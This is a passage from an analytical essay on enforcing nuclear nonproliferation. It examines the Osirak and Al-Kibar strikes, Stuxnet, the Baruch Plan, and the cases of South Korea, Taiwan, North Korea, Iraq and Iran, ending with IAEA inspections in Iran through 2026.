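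Governments also applied the principle inconsistently. Between 1984 and 1988 Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr at least seven times, while its diplomats were still campaigning against Israel over Osirak. Iran complained, but neither the Council nor the IAEA condemned those raids nearly as strongly as they had condemned Israel's. The criticism a state could expect for bombing a nuclear site in this period depended as much on its alliances and diplomacy as on what it had hit.

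### What Osirak could have produced

Whether the raid worked is a separate question from whether it was lawful, and depends first on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a running reactor. To produce it in quantity, Iraq would have had to put extra uranium in the core and in a blanket around it, then remove that uranium and chemically separate the plutonium.

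Reiter collects several estimates of the yearly output. The last column of the table divides them into the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid, 2004 | 25 kg | About 4 months |

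These figures differ by a factor of 25, partly because they assume different ways of running the reactor. The CIA thought that a uranium blanket could raise the output to 10 kg a year, but strongly believed that the IAEA or the French would notice one. Congressional researchers estimated shortly after the raid that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make a single bomb, even if it evaded every inspection.

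Evading inspections would have been difficult. By Reiter's account, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods, each about a metre long and weighing up to 20 kg, in and out of the reactor pool. IAEA inspectors planned to visit every two to four weeks and would probably have installed cameras. French technicians were there every day. Making plutonium would also have used more fuel than the reactor's research required, and France supplied the fuel. France had developed a new fuel enriched to only about 7%, which was less suitable for making plutonium and useless in a bomb, and wanted Iraq to take it instead of more highly enriched uranium.

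Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, argued after the raid that Iraq could have evaded these safeguards by producing plutonium between visits, or by blaming the war for a blackout that made the cameras useless. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for some months in 1980, saying that the Iranian bombing had made the site unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout that period, and that the IAEA accounted for all the fuel afterwards. Hamza's statements conflict. In 1998 he and the weapons expert David Albright wrote that Iraqi officials thought they could evade inspection, but in 2003 he told CNN that it had been difficult to cheat with that reactor.

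Reiter's argument is stronger, at least for Osirak. Iraq later deceived inspectors, but at sites they didn't know about. Safeguards worked best at places like Osirak, a declared reactor that depended on foreign technicians and fuel.

### The programme after the raid

Saddam's government detained Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's most important nuclear physicist, in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. He was still a prisoner a week before the raid. In September 1981 Saddam brought him back and told him to build something in secret that would deter Israel. Jafar eventually ran the whole programme.

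He also persuaded Saddam not to leave the NPT. According to one account that Reiter quotes, he argued, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them". IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. The Soviet intelligence service taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, and to build walls that would blow outwards in an explosion so that the structure could be repaired quickly. The raid made this deception easier because outsiders believed the danger was over.

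The best-known evidence of growth comes from Reiter, who draws partly on Hamza's CNN interview. His figures show the programme going from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 people and $10 billion after it. In the interview, Hamza described the $400 million as money Iraq had already invested, referring to the reactor and related Italian plants, and the $10 billion as the investment in the later secret programme. Neither is an annual budget, so the figures don't show that Iraq's yearly spending rose 25-fold.

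Other accounts give different figures. Sullivan writes of a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* cites Hamza's estimate of 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years. Hamza's reliability is disputed. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called him a professional liar, and Albright came to think Hamza had exaggerated his experience. Former American officials, including a director of the CIA, defended him. Jafar's memoir, which Reiter also cites for the staffing and spending, is probably a better source.

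The direction of the change is much less doubtful than its size. Imad Khadduri, another Iraqi nuclear scientist and a fierce critic of Hamza, says the scientists went ahead with unlimited resources after the raid. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators similarly concluded that losing the reactor and failing to replace it had forced Iraq to enrich uranium more secretly by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

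Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) makes this case most carefully. Jafar and other Iraqi scientists, whom she interviewed after 2003, described a programme that had been drifting before the raid. It lacked steady political direction, basic organization and facilities outside the reach of inspectors, and the war with Iran was draining the money it needed. She concludes that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". In an article that the New Statesman quotes, she wrote that by September 1981 the covert programme had its own staff, ample funds and a clear mandate from Saddam.

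Her conclusion conflicts with Hamza's claim that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Both could be partly true, since Saddam could have given the order before there was a working organization to carry it out. She also credits the raid with forcing Iraq onto a harder technical route, and the new programme was grossly inefficient. Still, Iraq stood close to a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

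### What Iraq would have done otherwise

Iraq had no nuclear bomb when an American-led coalition attacked it in January 1991, and supporters of the Osirak raid take this as evidence that it worked. Kenneth Pollack, a former official on the US National Security Council, argues that Israel only delayed Iraq, but just long enough to keep it from having a bomb in the Iran–Iraq War or the Gulf War. Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing". On this view, even a delay is valuable, because something else may happen before it ends.

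Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium, which brought supply, scientific and engineering problems that it couldn't solve in time. Tamsett adds that without the raid, Iraq could have used the same money to build secret reactors. Reiter replies that Iraq did start planning a secret reactor in 1985, but only after France declined to rebuild Osirak. The plan never got beyond theoretical studies and relied partly on parts salvaged from the bombed reactor. Reiter also disputes Tamsett's claim that the raid made foreign suppliers more careful, since Iraq bought equipment from several countries in the 1980s, including centrifuge technology from West Germany.

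A state needs both the material for a bomb and a working design. If it gets the material at date *M* and the design at date *D*, it can have a bomb no earlier than

*T* = max(*M*, *D*)

The raid clearly affected *M*. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb in 1993 or 1994, and Albright estimates it would have had enough for two by 1995. If Osirak could have produced 8 kg of plutonium undetected by the mid-1980s, the raid delayed *M* by most of a decade.

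But Iraq had not reached *D* by 1991 either. Its scientists still had to perfect the explosive lenses that compress the core, build a device to start the chain reaction, and make the weapon small enough for an aircraft or missile. Reiter argues that a smaller and poorer programme would hardly have solved these problems sooner. If so, Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 even if it had the plutonium, and the raid made no difference to the Gulf War.

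This argument is strong, but it treats the two dates as more independent than they probably were. A stock of plutonium might have persuaded Saddam to assign more people to the design. Hamza told CNN that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 in any case. Reiter takes him to mean that this would have happened without the raid, and finds that hard to believe because fewer scientists with less money would have had to make faster progress.

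The larger uncertainty is what Saddam would have done without the raid. He might have tried to divert plutonium from Osirak, been caught, and lost his French fuel. He might have used the reactor for years to train people, which Braut-Hegghammer thinks was its real purpose, and later built another that no inspector knew about. Or he might have neglected the programme while he fought Iran. The raid looks useful if it prevented a successful diversion, but if Saddam would have neglected the programme, Israel helped to create the one it feared. Nobody can observe which would have happened, though Saddam's ambitions make permanent neglect seem unlikely.

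Richard Betts, an American political scientist, predicted in 1981 that the raid would increase interest in nuclear weapons across the Arab world. In his 2006 article *The Osirak Fallacy*, he argued that there was no evidence the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons program at all. That seems a little too strong, because losing the reactor did close one route to a bomb. But that route was slow and closely watched, and Iraq replaced it with a larger, secret program. Based on evidence from Iraqi scientists, the raid probably led Iraq to make a serious attempt at a bomb sooner than it otherwise would have.

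That attempt ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990. After Iraq lost the war that followed, it was subjected to intrusive inspections, which uncovered and dismantled the programme. The bombing campaign had not done so, because pilots could hit only what their planners knew about. Its commander had nevertheless claimed in January 1991 to have thoroughly damaged Iraq's nuclear complex. Even the French uranium had survived the 1981 raid, and after invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to use it in a rushed effort to build a single bomb.

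### Syria in 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in the Syrian desert. In April 2008 American officials said it had been a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, built with North Korean help to make plutonium. They said it had been close to operation but not yet loaded with fuel. Syria, a member of the NPT, had not told the IAEA about the building. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

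Israel confirmed within weeks that it had attacked Syria but did not say what it had hit. Syria told the United Nations that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, without mentioning a target. It then cleared the site and put up a new building. Few governments protested, and the Security Council did nothing. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticized the United States for sharing its intelligence so late and Israel for bombing before inspectors could establish the facts.

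Nobody has shown that Syria built another reactor after Al-Kibar was destroyed, which makes that strike the best example of one that worked. Several differences from Osirak may explain the result. Syria depended on North Korea for a whole reactor and had no large nuclear establishment. It was also much poorer than Iraq had been before its war with Iran. Secrecy on both sides spared President Assad a public humiliation that he might have felt obliged to answer. Inspectors had never had access to Al-Kibar, so the attack didn't reduce what they could see of the project.

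It's hard to know how much weight each of these deserves. Civil war broke out in Syria less than four years after the strike, and by then the government had more urgent uses for its money. According to Fields, Iraq's secret programme made only fitful progress for about six years after the raid, so Syria may not have had time to show whether it would rebuild.

Sabotage can be less visible than an air strike. Stuxnet, malicious software that became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. Politically, it resembles the air strikes because Iran did not consent and the Security Council did not authorize it. A government that denies responsibility doesn't have to offer a legal justification, so other states cannot assess a claim of self-defence as they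 did Israel's in 1981. The victim can also play down the damage and avoid pressure to retaliate.

### When strikes delay a programme and when they drive it into hiding

Attacks on nuclear facilities, like those on Osirak and Al-Kibar, are relatively rare, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which surveys occasions on which states carried out or considered such attacks. For an earlier statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, he and Sarah Kreps compiled a dataset covering 1941 to 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, a country's nuclear facilities if they had fought it before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policies differed widely. The prospect of international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

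Those findings concern the decision to attack. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines the effect on the target, which is much harder to measure. Attackers choose the states they fear most, and those may also be the states most determined to rebuild, so simply comparing countries that were attacked with those that weren't would be misleading.

There are also very few clear cases. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer counts three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure: Osirak, Al-Kibar, and the Allied operations of 1942–43 against a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany. In each case, a larger event soon affected the outcome. Iraq invaded Kuwait, Syria collapsed into civil war, and Germany lost the war.

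Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far the programme has advanced. A state with hardly any nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive, and foreign suppliers may refuse to help again. A state that is part of the way to making its own nuclear material might give up or press on, because an attack raises the cost of a bomb but also gives the government a reason to want one. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and its scientists and officials have careers and budgets to protect. She thinks an attack could lead such a state to build its first weapon sooner.

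She offers this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit her own main case well. Iraq had very little nuclear industry in 1981, so by her hypothesis the raid should have discouraged it, yet Saddam responded by committing far more money and people. But Iraq had oil revenue, foreign companies willing to sell it equipment, and an enemy that had just shown it could bomb Baghdad. The stage of the programme probably matters less than whether the government can still pay for another attempt and has become more afraid of doing without a bomb.

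Strikes are therefore most likely to cause a lasting delay when the programme depends on one building and a foreign supplier who won't replace it, and when the government lacks the money or trained people to start again. It also helps if the government can give up quietly. Braut-Hegghammer adds that unless the attacker also addresses the fears that made the target want a bomb, the strike may only delay the programme. Iraq, Iran and Libya all offered at some point to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States.

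The danger that a strike will drive a nuclear programme underground is greatest when the scientists survive, the leaders conclude that only a bomb would have protected them, and they can spread the work over many sites. According to Reiter, Iraq, Iran and North Korea all dispersed and hid facilities after 1981. A later attacker would therefore have more targets to find, and less help finding them if the state had once admitted inspectors but no longer saw any benefit in doing so.

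## Cases between free consent and force

Most members of the NPT chose to join it, while Iraq had no say in the raid on Osirak. In many other cases, a government agreed to nuclear limits, but only because another state or the Security Council had penalized refusal or threatened to.

### When consent counts

A government's agreement means most when the government knows what it is agreeing to, has a reasonable alternative, and can leave if circumstances change. Even the NPT meets these conditions imperfectly, because a state that stays out may find few suppliers willing to sell it a reactor, as India did for decades.

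Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Many developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too, but Western governments resisted, and the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A government that signs a treaty to escape sanctions is therefore still bound by it.

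It is harder to say whether such consent counts morally. One approach is to compare what a state faces if it refuses with what it was entitled to before the demand. A man coerces his neighbour if he threatens to burn her car, but not if he threatens to stop lending her his. On this view, an ally's threat to withdraw its protection is quite different from an enemy's threat of an air strike. But the distinction is less clear if the weaker state has built its whole defence around the ally's promise.

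### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up if other states would accept an International Atomic Development Authority. His speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) proposed that the Authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, license the rest, and control the world's uranium. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know more than anyone who cheated. A coalition with verified AI would rely on a similar advantage.

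This would have made inspection much simpler than it is under the NPT. An inspector who found a nationally owned enrichment plant would not have needed to work out what it was for, because having one would itself have been a violation.

Baruch wanted states to agree in advance on penalties for building a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that a state seizing a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The plan drew on the State Department's Acheson–Lilienthal report, but automatic punishment went much further than that report recommended (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

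The Soviet Union made a counter-proposal within days. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled that Andrei Gromyko had proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks. The plans differed in which side took the risk first. The United States would dispose of its bombs under Baruch's plan only once the controls were working, by which time the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories. Gromyko's plan would have had the United States disarm before it knew how other countries would be checked.

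A better sequence might not have helped. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, as doubting that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The commission approved a version of the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

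The plan would have required very strong consent, because a state that joined could not later block its own punishment. But states were free not to join, and the Soviet Union refused.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, became interested in nuclear weapons after the United States decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country. In a 1975 interview quoted in *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers*, he said South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost American nuclear protection. By then his government was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

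South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) attributes this partly to Canada, which made ratification a condition of selling South Korea a reactor. The treaty allowed South Korea to buy a French reprocessing plant if it was under safeguards, but the United States wanted the purchase cancelled anyway. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* described a plan to warn Seoul that it could lose an American loan for its second power reactor, and to offer it a share in a future regional reprocessing plant. Lodal and Elliott acknowledged that the rules suppliers were then negotiating would be "considerably less stringent than those we would impose on South Korea".

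Seoul refused at first. In September 1975 its acting foreign minister told the American ambassador that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same. The next month the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. An American official replied that it could produce 20 kg of plutonium a year, or two and a half significant quantities, a point the ambassador called "devastating".

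Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, report that the United States had threatened to stop supporting South Korea's nuclear power programme and to break the alliance. But they think Park gave way mainly because the United States had shown it would defend him, by sending warships and flying B-52 bombers on practice runs after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in August 1976. Park's weapons designers had also made little progress, so he wasn't giving up much.

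Some researchers still wanted to keep open the option of building a bomb, and missile work resumed in 1977. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of weapons design, enrichment or reprocessing. The next government closed the weapons institutes in 1982, according to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020). South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had since done small undeclared experiments with plutonium and uranium, but it has never built a bomb.

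Taiwan took longer to persuade. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes American officials confronting its government three years in a row. In September 1976, Taiwan promised to stop all work on reprocessing. The next year, an American team and an IAEA inspector found suspicious activity at its main nuclear institute, and the United States demanded that the institute change the direction of its research. In 1978, after signs of a secret enrichment programme, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised again that Taiwan would not develop nuclear weapons, and complained that the United States was treating it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

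Despite these promises, Taiwan tried again in the late 1980s to build a secret plant for separating plutonium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. In January 1988 the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute disappeared with his family, apparently after working for the CIA. American officials then found a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material. Taiwan hadn't yet separated any plutonium, but the United States made it dismantle the chamber and shut down its research reactor.

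Both governments could have refused and had time to bargain, but neither had another protector to turn to. Chiang consented in the sense that he chose the less bad option, and the limit held because the United States kept checking.

Secrecy also made it easier for South Korea and Taiwan to give way. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Pauly 2021) argues that governments caught seeking a bomb are more likely to comply if they can deny breaking the rules. Both governments had said all along that their interest was peaceful, so they could cancel a plant without admitting a violation.

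### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors on that condition, but didn't conclude a safeguards agreement until 1992. IAEA laboratories soon found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection, which can cover undeclared sites, at two places that seemed to contain waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

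North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before the notice period ended, after talks with the United States. American officials considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon in 1994, but a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. That October, the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors.

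The freeze lasted eight years, but North Korea began seeking the means to enrich uranium. The agreement collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of doing so. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month, claiming that only one day of its original notice period remained. It tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council imposed increasingly severe sanctions over the next 11 years.

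North Korea's consent was freer than Taiwan's, since it could leave and survive. Its readiness to leave also won it the 1994 agreement. Inspectors had done their job by finding the discrepancy, but nobody was willing to accept the consequences of forcing North Korea to resolve it.

### Iraq under Resolution 687

Iraq had much less choice after the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and long-range missiles, and let inspectors remove or destroy what they found. The Council kept its sanctions in place in the meantime. In its letter of acceptance, Iraq complained that the terms were unjust and said it had no choice but to accept.

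This acceptance was probably legally valid, because the Council had authorized the war that produced it. The Council could also have imposed inspections without Iraq's agreement. Iraq had consented to that power in general when it joined the UN in 1945, but that is very weak consent to a particular inspector entering a particular building.

Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. In September they held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand over documents they had found. Even so, by early 1994 inspectors had removed all the bomb-grade uranium they knew of.

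Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country for failing to cooperate with them. They returned in late 2002, and the United States invaded a few months later. Investigators then found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme, but nobody outside Iraq could be sure of this during the four years without inspectors.

The United States also weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, so Iraq could expect punishment even if it complied. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, counts Iraq among several cases in which the United States damaged its own credibility in this way.

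### The 2015 Iran deal

Iran had more room to bargain. The Security Council had demanded that it stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. In July 2015, after about two years of talks, Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran kept the right to enrich, so the sanctions had not forced it to meet the Council's demand.

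For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. About 67.6% of that gas by weight is uranium, so the most uranium-235 the stock could contain was

300 × 0.676 × 0.0367 ≈ 7.4 kg

This is less than a third of the 25 kg in a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Iran also agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

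The Iran nuclear deal had an unusual way of preventing Russia or China from protecting Iran with a veto. If a participant complained to the Security Council that Iran was seriously violating the agreement, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. In 1946 Baruch had also wanted to prevent vetoes from protecting violators, though the punishment in the Iran deal was only a return to sanctions.

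The United States was the first to leave, in 2018. Wasil notes that the Trump administration considered the limits and inspections too weak. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. The United States restored its own sanctions, and Iran kept to the limits for about another year before exceeding them in July 2019.

### How much pressure lies behind the NPT

These were difficult cases, and ordinary NPT members have never received such demands. But some researchers think threats explain more of the treaty's success than the record suggests.

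Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the poor record of sanctions against nuclear programmes already under way is misleading, because the threat of sanctions has already discouraged the states with most to lose. Suppose ten governments are considering a bomb, and eight of them depend heavily on American trade or protection. If the threat of sanctions keeps those eight from starting and the other two go ahead despite being sanctioned, sanctions will seem to fail every time they are imposed, even though the threat prevented eight programmes.

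Using data for 1950 to 2000, Miller finds that this pattern fits the period since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat credible. In his dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he adds that a credible threat can also stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. Taiwan is one of his examples.

Critics in an H-Diplo/ISSF review forum object that Miller gives too little weight to two other influences in the same years, the Soviet Union and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporters began to restrict sales of sensitive technology. South Korea's case supports them, because Canada helped to stop the French plant and France agreed not to object if its company recovered its costs. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, Kissinger agreed that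 the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine pressure and consent in one theory. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce the few states that wanted a bomb regardless, and that they could afford this only because most states complied willingly. In simplified form, if *n* states need coercing, each at a cost *c*, and the superpowers value a working treaty at *B*, enforcement is worthwhile only when

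*nc* < *B*

Collusion also assured each superpower that the other would not take advantage of its restraint by letting its own allies build bombs.

Historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their account of why the superpowers began to cooperate. In a review collected by Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, he argues that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States mattered more than trouble with nuclear-armed allies such as France and China, and that Soviet leaders worried mainly about West Germany. His argument challenges their history more than the claim that enforcement depends on most states complying willingly.

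Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably complied willingly. Only about 30 states have ever explored building nuclear weapons, while the treaty has around 190 members. A government that never wanted a bomb gives up little by promising not to build one, and gains if its neighbours make the same promise. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) argues that nobody could have forced the states without weapons to renounce them, so the rules had to serve their core interests. Many also counted on a superpower's protection.

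The NPT they accepted in 1968, however, was due to last only 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, giving up their chance to make another fixed term depend on progress towards disarmament. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that dominance after the Cold War allowed the United States to entrench a regime that was widely considered unjust. States that benefit from the treaty can still have good reason to resent its terms.

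If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty also depends on the great powers continuing to work together. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding that cooperation.

### Six questions for any enforcement scheme

Asking only whether a state consented would put Taiwan in the same group as New Zealand. The cases differ in six ways that are easier to check:

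1. **Who makes the rule?** Iran negotiated its limits, while the Security Council wrote Iraq's.
2. **Who finds a breach?** An international agency has to justify its findings to many governments. A state that relies on its own intelligence doesn't, and Israel overstated what Iraq had done at Osirak.
3. **Who acts on it?** The IAEA found North Korea's discrepancy but had no power to make it explain.
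4. **Is the enforcer bound too?** The United States kept its own weapons while it told Taiwan to stop reprocessing.
5. **Can a party leave?** This depends on what leaving would cost as well as on the text of the agreement.
6. **What does a holdout face?** The answer may be lost trade, the loss of an ally, or an attack.

| Case | Who makes the rule? | Who finds a breach? | Who acts on it? | Is the enforcer bound too? | Can a party leave? | What does a holdout face? |
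|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | States, by treaty | IAEA | IAEA Board, then Security Council | Partly; five states keep their weapons | Yes, with three months' notice | Less nuclear trade |
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel | Israel | Israel | No | No | Air attack |
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | States, from an American draft | The Authority | UN members, without a veto | Yes, once controls work | No exit described | A continued American monopoly |
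| South Korea and Taiwan | United States | United States and IAEA | United States, with suppliers | No | Only by risking American protection | Loss of protection and nuclear supplies |
| North Korea | NPT members; in 1994, North Korea and the United States | IAEA and American intelligence | Security Council and United States | Partly | Yes, and it did | Sanctions and lost aid |
| Iraq after 1991 | Security Council | UN inspectors and IAEA | Security Council, but also the United States and Britain on their own | No | No | Sanctions, bombing and finally invasion |
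| Iran deal, 2015 | Iran and six powers | IAEA | Any participant, by triggering UN sanctions | Partly; they must lift sanctions | No exit clause, but the United States left | Sanctions |

The limits on South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq lasted longest, and those states were the least able to abandon them. But South Korea and Taiwan also received protection, which gave them a reason to do without a bomb, and Iraq's compliance didn't prevent the war that ended its limit. The three cases therefore don't show that harsher pressure works better.

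The only scheme that would have fully bound its enforcers was never adopted. Even under the Iran deal, which both sides negotiated, the United States could leave with far less harm to itself than Iran could. Any answer to the fifth question therefore has to cover the enforcers as well as the states they try to limit.

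## Iran, a programme both inspected and bombed

Iran stayed in the NPT after the 2015 deal broke down, and early in 2025 IAEA inspectors were still visiting its nuclear facilities almost every day. That June, Israel and the United States bombed several of those facilities. Iran's enrichment plants are a better test than Osirak of how inspections and strikes affect each other, because they had run under inspection for years. Osirak was also under safeguards, but inspectors had hardly begun work there when Israel destroyed it.

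### From the Board's finding to a second war

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) dates the IAEA's investigations of undeclared nuclear work in Iran to 2002, with a pause between 2015 and 2018. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, starting a 12-day war. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

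President Masoud Pezeshkian signed Iran's law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July, and the inspectors still in the country left two days later. In *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Darya Dolzikova explains that Iran would cooperate again only after receiving assurances about the safety of its facilities and scientists and about its right to enrich uranium, though she could not tell who was meant to give them.

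In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. UN sanctions returned that autumn under the mechanism in the 2015 deal, and Iran called the arrangement void. Iran had taken no steps to carry out the arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and formally ended it in November after the IAEA's Board passed another resolution. But by February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

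On 27 February 2026 the IAEA reported regular activity at the bombed sites but could not explain it without access (Bloomberg Government, *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day, and their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped all its field work in Iran because of the fighting (IAEA, 2026). The agency resumed in early June with one routine inspection at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant.

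Later that month the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on ending the war. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, the United States was to waive sanctions, and the two governments gave themselves 60 days to settle the rest. Within a week they were contradicting each other about whether inspectors could visit the bombed sites. Grossi thought supervision obviously required inspection, and told reporters, "This is going to happen" (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites*, 2026). Inspectors had still not visited the bombed sites by early December.

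On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. The June 2025 finding needed this second resolution to reach the Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any penalty. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group therefore called it "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

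By then, two enforcement schemes had operated side by side. In one, the IAEA found a breach, and its Board took 15 months to refer it to a Security Council that could not agree. In the other, Israel relied on its own intelligence, attacked within a day, and brought in the United States, while both countries kept their own nuclear weapons.

The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Grossi suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News. When the Board met the following week, Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's deputy foreign minister had just ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war was permanently over and the United States had met Iran's terms. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organization, Mohammad Eslami, said that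 the IAEA could not demand inspections of such sites while refusing to condemn the attacks on them (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

### What inspectors can no longer see

Inspectors last verified Iran's uranium enriched to 60% on 10 June 2025, three days before the first Israeli strikes, according to NDTV Profit. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg on 13 June, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick. The agency has now gone about 18 months without continuity of knowledge. It believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, and Grossi has said a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan, but the IAEA has been unable to measure the material.

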